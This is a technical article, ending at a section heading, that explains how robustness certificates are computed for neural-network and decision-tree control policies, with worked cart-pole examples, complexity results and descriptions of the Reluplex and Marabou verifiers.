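# Robustness certification of neural-network controllers compared with verification of decision-tree policies

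## Controllers, input perturbations and what a certificate states

A controller is a rule that reads the measured state of a system and chooses an action, such as how hard to brake or which way to push. Engineers have long derived such rules from equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a program finds the rule by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting the rule to collect more reward, a number that scores progress on the task. Researchers in that field call a controller a policy. Most learned policies are neural networks, but a minority are decision trees, which reach an action through a chain of yes-or-no tests.

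Both kinds of controller act on measurements, which contain errors. Robustness certification means proving that errors up to a stated size cannot change the controller's action, or that they cannot lead the controlled system into danger. A proof of either claim is a certificate, and a program that looks for such proofs is a verifier. The two claims are easy to confuse, but the second is usually much harder to prove. The difficulty also depends on the type of controller. When a verifier cannot answer a question about one decision by a neural network, the same question about a single tree can often be answered quickly and exactly.

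### Cart-pole and two ways to control it

The standard small example is cart-pole. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and the controller pushes the cart to keep the pole from falling. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe the state by four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ from upright and angular velocity ω. At every time step the controller reads all four and pushes left or right; some versions allow any force within limits. A run commonly stops after 200 steps, and a controller that keeps the pole up throughout scores 200.

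Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero, so the next layer receives max(0, Wx + b) (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*). The last layer skips this replacement. If the controller chooses from a set of actions, the network outputs a score for each one, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. If the action is a continuous force, the output is the force.

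Each unit in such a network either passes its value on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function of its input, so overall it consists of many linear pieces that join at kinks. The number of possible patterns is the first source of difficulty in checking networks exactly, even for control networks, which can be very small by the standards of the field. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) balance the pole with 16 units per hidden layer. Two hidden layers of that size have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, conceivable on-off patterns, though far fewer can actually occur.

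Each test in an axis-aligned decision tree compares one variable with one constant. The first test might be whether ω exceeds 0; the answer leads to a second test, perhaps on θ, and eventually to a leaf that holds an action. All inputs that reach the same leaf satisfy the same one-variable inequalities, so they fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such trees can be very small. On a version of cart-pole in which the cart must also travel to the right, Bastani and colleagues reached the full 200 points with a single test. Researchers often obtain a tree by distillation, in which they train a network and then fit a tree to the network's actions. A certificate for that tree does not apply to the network it imitates.

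### Errors in the input

Everett lists sensor noise, imperfect state estimates and deliberate attacks as the usual sources of input error. In each case the controller receives a wrong value, but the true state of the system is unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) define the problem this way in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, an adversary gives the controller another state ν(s). The controller acts on ν(s), but the environment evolves from s. Suppose a pole balanced on a cart leans one degree to the right, but the sensor reports one degree to the left. The controller pushes the cart left, which is correct for the reported state but makes the real pole fall to the right faster. A pole that is heavier than expected is a different problem, because the readings are correct but the system responds differently.

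Input errors can do considerable damage even on easy tasks. When Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) added random noise to all four cart-pole readings in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the average score of a deep Q-network (a network that estimates the future reward of each action) fell from 199 to 141. Deliberate errors do more damage than random noise. On InvertedPendulum, a task similar to cart-pole with a top score of 1,000, the strongest of Zhang and colleagues' attacks reduced a conventionally trained network's score from 1,000 to 92.

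A proof has to say which errors it covers. The perturbation set B(s) contains every input the controller might receive when the true state is s, and the standard choice is the L-infinity ball of radius ε:

B(s) = { s' : |s'ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every variable i }

This ball is shaped like a box. Every variable may be off by up to ε at the same time, in whichever combination of directions does the most harm.

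A single ε makes little sense when the variables have different units. With positions in metres and angles in radians, ε = 0.05 allows an error of five centimetres in the cart's position and nearly three degrees in the pole's angle, a pair of tolerances that an engineer would be unlikely to choose. Zhang and colleagues rescale the variables to comparable spreads and apply ε to the normalised states. Everett gives each variable its own εᵢ, with εᵢ = 0 for a variable that the controller measures without error. Wang and colleagues perturb only the reading of the pole's angle. Comparing certified radii from these set-ups therefore requires converting the units first.

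The size of ε is also a modelling choice. For a sensor with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, Everett suggests ε = 2σ, which covers about 95% of readings. In a run of 200 steps, about ten readings per sensor would still fall outside this range, and the certificate gives no guarantee on those steps.

### Robustness of one decision

The simplest thing to certify is a single decision. A controller with discrete actions is robust at state s when

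π(s') = π(s) for all s' in B(s),

where π(s) is the action the controller π takes at s. Bastani and colleagues use this definition with the L-infinity ball, and the largest ε for which it holds is the robustness radius at s.

Two toy rules show how the radius depends on the form of the controller. In a state with θ = 0.02 and ω = 0.05, a tree that pushes right whenever ω > 0 keeps its action until the error in ω reaches 0.05, whatever happens to θ, so its radius is 0.05. A linear rule that pushes right whenever 2θ + ω > 0 starts from a margin of 0.09. Errors of size ε in both readings can reduce that margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε, so the action flips at ε = 0.03. A ReLU network behaves like the linear rule within one linear piece, but a ball may overlap a great many pieces. Certifying a network means showing that the chosen action's score stays above each rival's score over the whole ball.

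Continuous actions need a different formulation, because almost any change in the input changes the force slightly. The certificate states that the output stays within an allowed range for every input in the set. Wang and colleagues, for example, seek a bound ū on the size of the control action that holds for all measurements of size at most ȳ.

Both versions fit a common scheme described in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), which specifies a set of admissible inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then checks whether any admissible input leads to a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must never choose "forward" under any admissible noise. This property is weaker than constancy because the robot may switch between left and right, but stronger in that it requires the action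 to be acceptable. A controller that always pushes right satisfies constancy at every state, with an infinite radius, even though it fails to keep the pole upright.

### Safety of the closed loop

The controller and the system form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next input. Closed-loop verification checks whether every trajectory from a given set of starting states stays safe. Bastani and colleagues consider cart-pole without input errors. They require the pole's deviation from upright to stay below a limit at every later step, for every start with all four variables within 0.05 of zero. Wang and colleagues let an adversary add a bounded input error at every time step, indefinitely, and require the state to remain within its limits for every such sequence of errors.

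Proofs of this kind need a model of how the system moves, but a certificate for a single decision does not. Bastani and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying single-decision certificates.

The two claims are tightly linked in one case. If a deterministic system runs from a known start without errors, and a verifier has proved that the controller's discrete action is constant over B(s) at every state s along this run, then errors within B(s) cannot change the first action. The second state is therefore the same as before, so the second action is too, and so on to the end of the run. Zhang and colleagues reason this way about the video game Pong. They certified every action of one network in their test games and concluded that no perturbation within ε could change its score. Such a proof shows that the outcome of the undisturbed run is preserved, whether it is good or bad.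 The always-right controller passes the same test, and it drops its pole at the same moment with or without noise.

Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still eventually violate safety because errors compound. By the argument just given, this cannot happen to a discrete controller with certificates all along its path, but it can when the certificate allows the output to vary within a range. A slightly wrong force leads to a slightly wrong next state, the next error starts from there, and after a hundred steps the system may be in a state that no certificate covers. The system can also reach an uncovered state when the verifier has examined only a sample of states, which is common practice.

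Safety also does not require robustness at every state. A controller that balances a pole must push left in some states and right in others, and the robustness radius is zero on the border between the two regions. On a continuous state space, only a constant policy has a positive radius everywhere. Near the balanced position, either push may be harmless, so a tiny radius there does not by itself show that the controller is unsafe. That depends on how the system behaves after the push.

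### What testing leaves open

A high average reward shows only that a controller did well, as measured by that reward, in the runs tested. Bastani and colleagues distilled a cart-pole network into a decision tree that scored a perfect 200, then found that neither the tree nor the original network was stable in the control-engineering sense of returning to the balanced position. The reward required only that the pole stay above a given height. Wang and colleagues report that many networks with perfect reward become unstable in simulations longer than their training runs. In a simplified Pong, a tree trained by Bastani and colleagues played perfectly in 50 test games, but a verifier then found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball.

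Failed attacks are better evidence of robustness than good scores, but their value as evidence depends on the attacker's skill. Zhang and colleagues tried several attacks on a network that controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. The network scored about 4,620 without interference. Three attacks, one of them random noise, left the score above 4,460, so the network would have seemed robust on those results alone. For a fourth attack, the researchers trained an estimate of how much each action was worth to this controller, then used it to choose errors in the sensor readings that led to the worst actions. With the same ε, this attack reduced the score to 914.

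Wang and colleagues studied a linear approximation of the cart-pole system, allowing an error of up to 0.07 degrees in the angle reading. Over a million steps with random errors, the pole never strayed more than about 0.07 degrees from upright, and a statistician might have put the chance of a larger swing at one in a million. An error sequence designed to excite the resonance of the closed loop then produced a swing of about 0.44 degrees, six times as large, within 2,500 steps. The pole was in no danger of falling at such small angles, but random sampling had greatly underestimated the worst case even with only one noisy sensor. With more sensors, there are more combinations of errors to miss.

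### Sound, complete and exact verifiers

A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. A "safe" verdict is a certificate only if the verifier is sound. An attack program is not sound, because it can fail to find a counterexample that exists.

Many neural-network verifiers are sound but not complete. They compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on B(s), but to run faster they let this region be larger than the true set of outputs. If the region contains no forbidden output, the property holds. If it does contain one, the network may still not produce that output for any input in B(s), so the result is "unsure". A complete verifier continues, by splitting the problem or searching exhaustively, until it has either a proof or a concrete input that violates the property. Marzari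 and colleagues class Marabou, a constraint solver for networks, as sound and complete, and NNV 2.0, which propagates sets of inputs through the network, as sound only.

An exact method computes a quantity such as the robustness radius, while an incomplete verifier computes a safe bound on it. If the radius at some state is 0.03, an exact method returns 0.03, but an incomplete verifier may certify only 0.02. That certificate is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the controller is robust to errors of 0.025. A certified radius can be small because the controller is fragile or because the verifier's bound is loose.

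Two of the Pong networks that Zhang and colleagues trained kept the maximum score of 21 under attacks that changed every pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. They trained one with the same kind of guaranteed bounds that a verifier computes, and could certify 100% of its actions. They trained the other against simulated attacks, and could certify none. Because their bounds were sound but not complete, the second network may be safe despite the failed certification, but its score under attack does not prove that it is.

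## Why a single decision tree can be checked exactly and a neural network is hard to check

A decision tree and a ReLU network both divide the space of measurements into flat-sided regions. In each region, an axis-aligned tree takes one fixed action, while a network applies one linear function. For either controller, a program could find the robustness radius at a state by finding the nearest input in each region that changes the action and keeping the smallest distance. This works well for a tree because it stores every region explicitly as a leaf. A network stores only its weights, and the number of regions they produce can grow exponentially with the number of units.

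A small neural network can represent a policy that would require a much larger decision tree. For example, with a single input x, two ReLU units can compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If a second layer applies the same function to the result, the graph has two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten such layers use 20 units and produce 512 peaks. A controller that pushes right whenever the final output exceeds ½ changes its action 1,024 times between x = 0 and x = 1, and a tree would need 1,025 leaves to reproduce it.

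### The exact algorithm for a tree

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the exact algorithm for a single tree. The algorithm starts at the root with a box that contains every possible input, so each variable has the interval (−∞, ∞). Suppose the root tests whether variable t is at most η. The left child gets the same box with the upper end of t's interval lowered to η, and the right child gets it with the lower end raised to η. Every later test changes one interval in the same way. The box at each leaf, (a₁, b₁] × … × (a_d, b_d], contains exactly the inputs the tree sends to that leaf.

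The next step is to measure how far the state s lies from each leaf box. In variable i the gap is aᵢ − sᵢ if the state lies below the interval, sᵢ − bᵢ if it lies above, and 0 if it lies inside. An L-infinity ball lets every variable be wrong by up to ε at once, so only the largest gap counts:

dist(s, leaf) = max over i of max(aᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − bᵢ, 0)

The robustness radius is the smallest such distance over all leaves with a different action:

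radius(s) = min of dist(s, leaf) over all leaves whose action is not π(s)

This answer is exact because the leaf boxes cover the whole input space without overlapping. An error changes the action only if it moves the reading into a box with a different action, so any error smaller than the distance to the nearest such box leaves the action unchanged. Whether an error exactly equal to that distance changes the action depends on which side of the threshold includes the boundary.

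For a tree with n nodes and d input variables, the procedure takes O(nd) time, so the work grows at most in proportion to n times d. Chen and colleagues reduce this to O(n) by keeping a running maximum of the gaps while moving down the tree, since each test changes only one interval. (Their printed pseudocode starts the minimum over leaves at 0, where it would stay, but it has to start at infinity.) The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for the video game Pong has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, and uses seven variables. Even the slower version computes only about 2,700 gaps to find the tree's exact radius at a state.

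### A worked example

A small decision tree for the cart-pole task might read the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. If θ ≤ 0.02, it pushes the cart left when ω ≤ 0.5 and right otherwise. If θ > 0.02, it pushes right. When the current state is θ = −0.01 and ω = 0.1, the tree pushes left.

| Leaf box | Action | Gap in θ | Gap in ω | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ ≤ 0.02 and ω ≤ 0.5 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
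| θ ≤ 0.02 and ω > 0.5 | right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| θ > 0.02, any ω | right | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

Two leaves output "push right", at distances 0.4 and 0.03, so the radius is 0.03. An angle-sensor error slightly above 0.03 in θ is enough to flip the action, while an error in ω alone would have to exceed 0.4.

The nearest leaf can change when each variable has its own tolerance. If the angular-velocity sensor is twenty times as noisy as the angle sensor, the program should divide each gap by its variable's relative tolerance, which is 20 for ω and 1 for θ. The gap of 0.4 in ω then counts as 0.02 and the gap in θ still counts as 0.03, so the leaf in the middle row of the table becomes the nearest. The tree tolerates errors of 0.02 in the angle combined with errors of 0.4 in the angular velocity.

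Checking a tree is no harder under other measures of error. A program can find the nearest point of a box one variable at a time, whatever rule combines the gaps into a distance, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives the same O(nd) running time for every L_p norm, a family that includes straight-line distance. Chen and colleagues also point out that the perturbation set can be any box. To model a dead sensor, a program gives that variable an infinite interval, fixes the others, and looks up which leaf boxes overlap the result. In the example, a dead angular-velocity sensor can change the action at θ = −0.01 but not at θ = 0.05, where the tree pushes right regardless of ω.

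If the leaves hold forces instead of discrete actions, the program finds every leaf box that overlaps the perturbation set and returns the smallest and largest force among them. Some trees, including one that Bastani and colleagues fitted to a stabilising cart-pole controller, hold a linear function of the state in each leaf. The largest force within one overlap is still easy to find, because the program can set each variable separately to the end of its interval that gives the larger force.

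### The same radius from a linear program

Bastani and colleagues compute a tree's radius another way. For each leaf with a different action, they set up a linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The program looks for an input s that makes the number ε as small as possible. The input must pass every test on the path to the leaf, and each of its variables must be within ε of its value in the current state.

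The program printed in Bastani and colleagues' paper has "max" where this search needs "min". As printed, it has no solution, because increasing ε only loosens the constraints, so ε can grow forever. The constraint for right-hand branches also has a sign error, because it negates the variable but not the threshold. In the worked example, the leaf with θ > 0.02 would get the constraint −θ ≤ 0.02 instead of −θ ≤ −0.02. The state θ = −0.01 already satisfies the incorrect constraint, so the program would return a radius of zero. Bastani and colleagues report radii between 0.5 and 2.8 for their Pong tree, so the mistakes probably affect only the printed formula.

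With these corrections, the linear program and the gap formula give the same result. An axis-aligned tree doesn't need the linear program, because each of its tests involves only one variable, so moving θ into its interval doesn't move ω out of its own. The linear program becomes useful when a test combines several variables.

### Preimages, volumes and counting

The region where a tree chooses "push left", called the preimage of that action, is also easy to read from the leaf boxes. It is the union of all boxes whose leaf holds that action. Since the boxes do not overlap, the program can find the region's volume by multiplying the side lengths of each box and adding the results.

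Suppose that in the worked example θ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 and ω from −1 to 1, a total area of 0.8. The left-pushing leaf covers 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33, the two right-pushing leaves cover 0.11 and 0.36, and the three areas add up to 0.8. The same arithmetic gives the share of states in which a tree breaks a rule. Suppose the controller must never push left when the pole leans right and is swinging further right, that is, when θ and ω are both positive. These states have an area of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the left-pushing leaf overlaps them in a rectangle of area 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The tree therefore breaks the rule in exactly 5% of the states the rule covers.

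For networks, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calls this fraction the violation rate and proves that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle when a computer can check any one proposed solution quickly. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves them in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The theorem concerns inputs on a finite grid, such as all numbers with a fixed number of decimals, so the answer is a count rather than a volume.

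Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violating point and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. In their illustration with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, or 87.7%. Larger cases took much longer. For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. It did not finish within 24 hours on any of the networks of the same size with five or ten inputs.

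Part of this computation is needed because the method covers the region with boxes. The border between safe and violating inputs is usually at an angle to the axes, so the boxes have to get smaller and smaller along it. A decision tree's borders are parallel to the axes, so the tree already divides the input space into boxes.

### How logical clauses become ReLU units

Counting violations is at least as hard as checking whether any exist, and for neural networks even checking is hard in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that checking is NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear inequalities describe the admissible inputs and the forbidden outputs.

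A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve all of them and prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

The claim by Katz and colleagues was right, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). One gap was in the argument that every "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess a violating input and run the network on it, but inputs consist of real numbers, and their argument didn't limit how many digits these might need. Sälzer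 and Lange instead guess which units are on and which are off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a violating input with this pattern exists.

The other half of the proof translates logic into networks. The starting point is 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem about variables that are either true or false. A formula consists of clauses with three terms each, and every clause needs at least one true term. An example from Sälzer and Lange has four variables and three clauses:

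(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The task is to find truth values that satisfy all the clauses at once, or to show that none exist. A network that encodes this task has one input between 0 and 1 for each logical variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

One difficulty is that a network also accepts values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these with the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1), which was supposed to stay between 0 and ε only when x was close to 0 or 1. But when ε is small, both terms are zero at x = 0.5, so 0.5 passes the test. Katz and colleagues fixed this flaw in a later version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange offer a different repair, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½. For inputs from 0 to 1, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.

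Each clause then needs one more ReLU unit, which computes max(0, 1 − T). Here T is the sum of the clause's terms, and a negated variable contributes 1 − x. If at least one term is fully true, T is at least 1 and the unit outputs 0. If all three are false, the unit outputs 1. For n variables, the complete network has one hidden layer and a single output:

y = Σ over variables of [max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½)] − Σ over clauses of max(0, 1 − T_j)

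The first sum is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum can only lower the result. The output therefore equals n/2 if and only if the inputs encode truth values that satisfy every clause.

For the example formula, n/2 is 2 and the network has 11 ReLU units. The inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfy all three clauses and give y = 2. The inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) violate the middle clause, and the penalty lowers y to 1. When all inputs are ½, there is no clause penalty, but the first sum is 0, so y = 0.

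The same question arises when checking a controller's robustness. Suppose a controller pushes left if y is at least 2 and right otherwise. When all four readings are ½, it pushes right. The L-infinity ball of radius ½ around this state is the whole cube of inputs between 0 and 1, so the controller is robust at ε = ½ exactly when no truth values satisfy the formula. Here it is not robust, because the inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) make it push left. A verifier that could quickly answer every such question, for any number of inputs, could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

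Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Proving robustness means showing that no violation exists, and deciding this is coNP-complete. Running the network once on a violating input confirms the violation, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works for every robust network.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer and one output, as in the construction above. In other constructions, it remains NP-hard when every unit has at most two inputs with non-zero weight, or when every weight and bias takes one of three values (one negative, zero and one positive). If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, however, a verifier can solve one linear program for each on-off pattern, and the total time is polynomial in the size of the rest of the problem.

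### Oblique tests

A tree is harder to check when a single test can combine several variables, as in "push right if 2θ + ω > 0". The leaves of such an oblique tree are polytopes, regions with flat sides at any angle. With only one test, the distance is still easy to compute, as the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The distance to a leaf behind several oblique tests takes more work to compute, because a change that satisfies one test may make another harder to satisfy.

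Suppose a leaf requires both x + y ≥ 1 and x − y ≥ 1, and the state is x = 0, y = 0. Errors of 0.5 in x and y are enough to pass either test alone, with x increasing in both cases and y increasing for the first test but decreasing for the second. To pass both tests, x must be at least 1, because adding the two inequalities gives 2x ≥ 2. The true distance to the leaf is therefore 1, twice what checking each test separately gives.

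Linear programming can compute the exact robustness radius of a single oblique tree. The linear program that Bastani and colleagues wrote for axis-aligned trees, once corrected, only needs a weighted sum in place of the single variable in each test. Each leaf requires one solver call instead of a few subtractions, but linear programs take polynomial time, so the running time remains predictable. Volumes are also harder to compute, because the volume of a general polytope is not a product of side lengths.

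### Tree ensembles

Checking becomes hard when a controller combines many trees. In a tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, each leaf holds a number. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the controller chooses its action from the sum of those leaves' numbers. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes this sum positive, even when the trees are axis-aligned.

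Their proof also starts from 3-SAT, but it needs only one small tree per clause. Each tree tests whether the inputs for its three variables exceed 0.5. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false, and the leaf at its end has value −n, where n is the number of clauses. All other leaves have value 1. For the three-clause formula above, the inputs (0, 1, 1, 0) reach a leaf with value 1 in every tree, so the total is 3. The inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) make the middle clause false, so the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. A positive total is possible only if some input satisfies every clause.

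Each of these trees is trivial to check alone because its best leaf is always worth 1. Adding the best leaf values gives 3 whether or not the formula has a solution, because leaves chosen separately may contradict each other. For example, one may require x₀ > 0.5 and another x₀ ≤ 0.5. A verifier has to choose one leaf from each tree so that a single input can reach them all. With 20 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. One could merge the ensemble into a single tree and apply the exact algorithm, but the merged tree may have a leaf for every combination that can occur.

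Chen and colleagues describe more precisely when this is hard. They draw a graph in which each leaf is a point, and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair of axis-aligned boxes in a group overlaps, all of them share a common region. A consistent choice of leaves is therefore a group of mutually connected points, one from each tree. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d input variables, listing these groups takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The second expression is polynomial when d is fixed. For the 20 trees above and the four variables of cart-pole, it comes to about 3 × 10¹², which is large but far below 10³⁰.

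Ensembles can also be trained to avoid the problem. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* describes "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees keep their thresholds on the same variable far enough apart that a small error cannot cross two of them at once. Checking such an ensemble takes O(N + m log m) time for m trees with total size N. However, the training procedure may only produce ensembles that meet this spacing requirement.

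### What worst-case hardness predicts about a small network

Even small neural networks can be challenging to verify. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues this from NP-completeness, but the theorem alone does not imply it, because NP-completeness describes how difficult the hardest cases become as problems grow without limit. A particular cart-pole controller has a fixed number of units and inputs, and its weights are learned in training rather than chosen to encode a logic problem.

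The difficulty of checking a network depends heavily on its number of inputs. The translation from 3-SAT needs a new input for every logical variable, while cart-pole has four inputs however large the network is. Each unit in the first hidden layer cuts the input space with one flat surface, and 16 such cuts divide a four-dimensional space into at most 2,517 regions. A second layer of 16 units can cut each region 16 more times, dividing it into at most 2,517 smaller ones. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units, the size that Wang and colleagues used to balance the pole, therefore has at most about 6.3 million linear pieces, compared with 4.3 billion conceivable on-off patterns. Solving a small linear program for each piece would be wasteful but feasible. By the same reasoning, the two-input networks on which exact counting took more than three hours have at most about 280,000 pieces,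 so the theorem about counting does not fully explain those running times.

A robustness question also covers only a small part of the input space, where most units may never switch on or off. At the state from the worked example, θ = −0.01 and ω = 0.1, a unit that computes max(0, 2θ + ω − 0.5) is off because 2θ + ω − 0.5 equals −0.42. Errors of up to ε in each input can raise that value by at most 3ε, so the unit stays off for every ε below 0.14, and a verifier checking ε = 0.03 can delete it. If only ten units can still switch, the verifier has at most 1,024 on/off patterns to try, however many units the network has.

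Katz and colleagues observed a similar effect in practice. A naive search through a network with n ReLU units may split into 2ⁿ cases. They found that their program, Reluplex, could ignore many of the units by delaying these splits, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. With it they proved several properties of ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, although 2³⁰⁰ is far too many cases for any computer to list. Kantchelian and colleagues likewise note after their hardness proof for tree ensembles that the ensembles ordinary training produces may be easy in practice.

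Chen and colleagues found that the time needed for an exact check can vary widely between trained models. They computed exact radii for tree ensembles that classify data, using a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A model with 4 trees took about a hundredth of a second per example. A model with 1,000 shallow trees and 784 input variables took 23 seconds, but one with 300 deeper trees and only 28 variables took 68 minutes. Neither the number of trees nor the number of inputs predicts this order. For the slowest model, a faster method that returns only a safe lower bound took 1.3 seconds and certified 79% of the exact radius on average.

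Checking a tree ensemble and checking a ReLU network are both NP-hard, but the time they take in practice can differ greatly. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues found in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* that ensemble controllers were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural controllers they imitated.

Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out a complete verifier that runs in polynomial time on every network. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that branch and bound, which splits the inputs into smaller regions until the verifier gives a clear answer for each one, needs exponentially many calls to the verifier in the worst case. An engineer can work out beforehand how much computation an exact check of a single tree will take from the number of nodes and variables, but for a network usually has to run the verifier with a time limit.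 If the time runs out, the engineer still doesn't know whether the controller is robust.

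## How one decision of a neural controller is certified

Errors in the measurements change the decision of a neural controller with discrete actions only if they lift a rival action's score above that of the chosen one. For the chosen action a and a rival r, the score gap at an input s' is

g(s') = f_a(s') − f_r(s')

where f_a and f_r are the two scores. The decision at state s is robust if this gap stays positive for every s' in the perturbation set B(s) and for every rival. Everett turns this into one minimisation problem per rival, which is to find the smallest gap anywhere in B(s). A cart-pole controller with two possible pushes needs one such problem. An ACAS Xu network, which chooses among five steering advisories, needs four. The verifier does not have to find the minimum itself, because any guaranteed lower bound above zero is a certificate.

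Both scores are weighted sums of the same hidden units, so a verifier can subtract one set of weights from the other and treat the gap between the scores as the network's only output. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) recommend this step in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* because it gives better bounds. Suppose the two scores are h + 0.1 and h, where h can be anything from 0 to 1. Their separate ranges overlap, which suggests that the action might change, but the gap is always 0.1.

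A gap with one input and one ReLU is enough to compare the main methods:

g(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x, for x between −1 and 1

Here x is a single normalised reading, the true state is x = 0, and ε is 1. When x is positive, the ReLU passes it on and the gap is 0.2 + 0.5x. When x is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and the gap is 0.2 − 0.5x. The smallest gap is therefore 0.2, at x = 0, and the decision is robust. (In a strictly layered network, a second unit that computes max(0, x + 1) can carry x through the hidden layer, because it never switches off in this range.)

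### Searching case by case

Reluplex, the program by Katz and colleagues, searches for an input that violates the property. In the example, it would search for an x between −1 and 1 with g(x) ≤ 0. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. All other relations in the network are linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can handle them. Reluplex allows the two variables to violate the ReLU relation temporarily and corrects them during the search.

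Let y be the output of the ReLU, so the gap is g = 0.2 + y − 0.5x. The search starts at x = 0 and y = 0, where the gap of 0.2 is too large. Raising x to 0.4 brings the gap down to 0, but y should then be 0.4. Setting y to 0.4 while holding the gap at 0 forces x up to 1.2, which is outside its range. Moving x back to 1 forces y to 0.3, but it should be 1.

These repairs cannot succeed, because no violating input exists. After a fixed number of repairs to the same ReLU (five, in the experiments by Katz and colleagues), the program splits the problem into two cases. If the unit is on, then y = x and x ≥ 0. If it is off, then y = 0 and x ≤ 0. In both cases the gap g is at least 0.2, which contradicts g ≤ 0 and proves that the decision is robust.

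With many units, the splits form a tree. Reluplex keeps this tree small by tightening the range of every variable during the search, which often shows that other units can only be on or only off. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to its cause. If a contradiction that appears after the eighth split already follows from the fifth, Reluplex undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

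Reluplex is sound and complete as an algorithm, but Katz and colleagues implemented it with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They measured the accumulated rounding error and restored the equations when it grew too large. They acknowledge that these safeguards do not guarantee soundness.

Marabou, which began as a new implementation of Reluplex, addresses this weakness by producing a proof that another program can check. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the proof as a tree with one branch for each case and a set of multipliers at the end of each branch. The multipliers combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. In the example, the case x ≥ 0 needs a single multiplier of 0.5. Multiplying x ≥ 0 by 0.5 and adding 0.2 gives 0.2 + 0.5x ≥ 0.2, which contradicts g ≤ 0. Checking such a proof requires only arithmetic. The 2024 version could not produce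 proofs in some modes, including parallel solving.

Marabou 2.0 also replaced Reluplex's repair procedure with DeepSoI, which adds up how far each ReLU pair is from agreeing and tries to reduce the total. The total reaches zero only at a true solution. If DeepSoI has to split, it picks the unit with the largest effect on the total. Marabou recomputes bounds for the whole network at each stage of the search, using the linear method described below, so search methods and bounding methods are no longer clearly separate.

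### One binary variable per undecided ReLU

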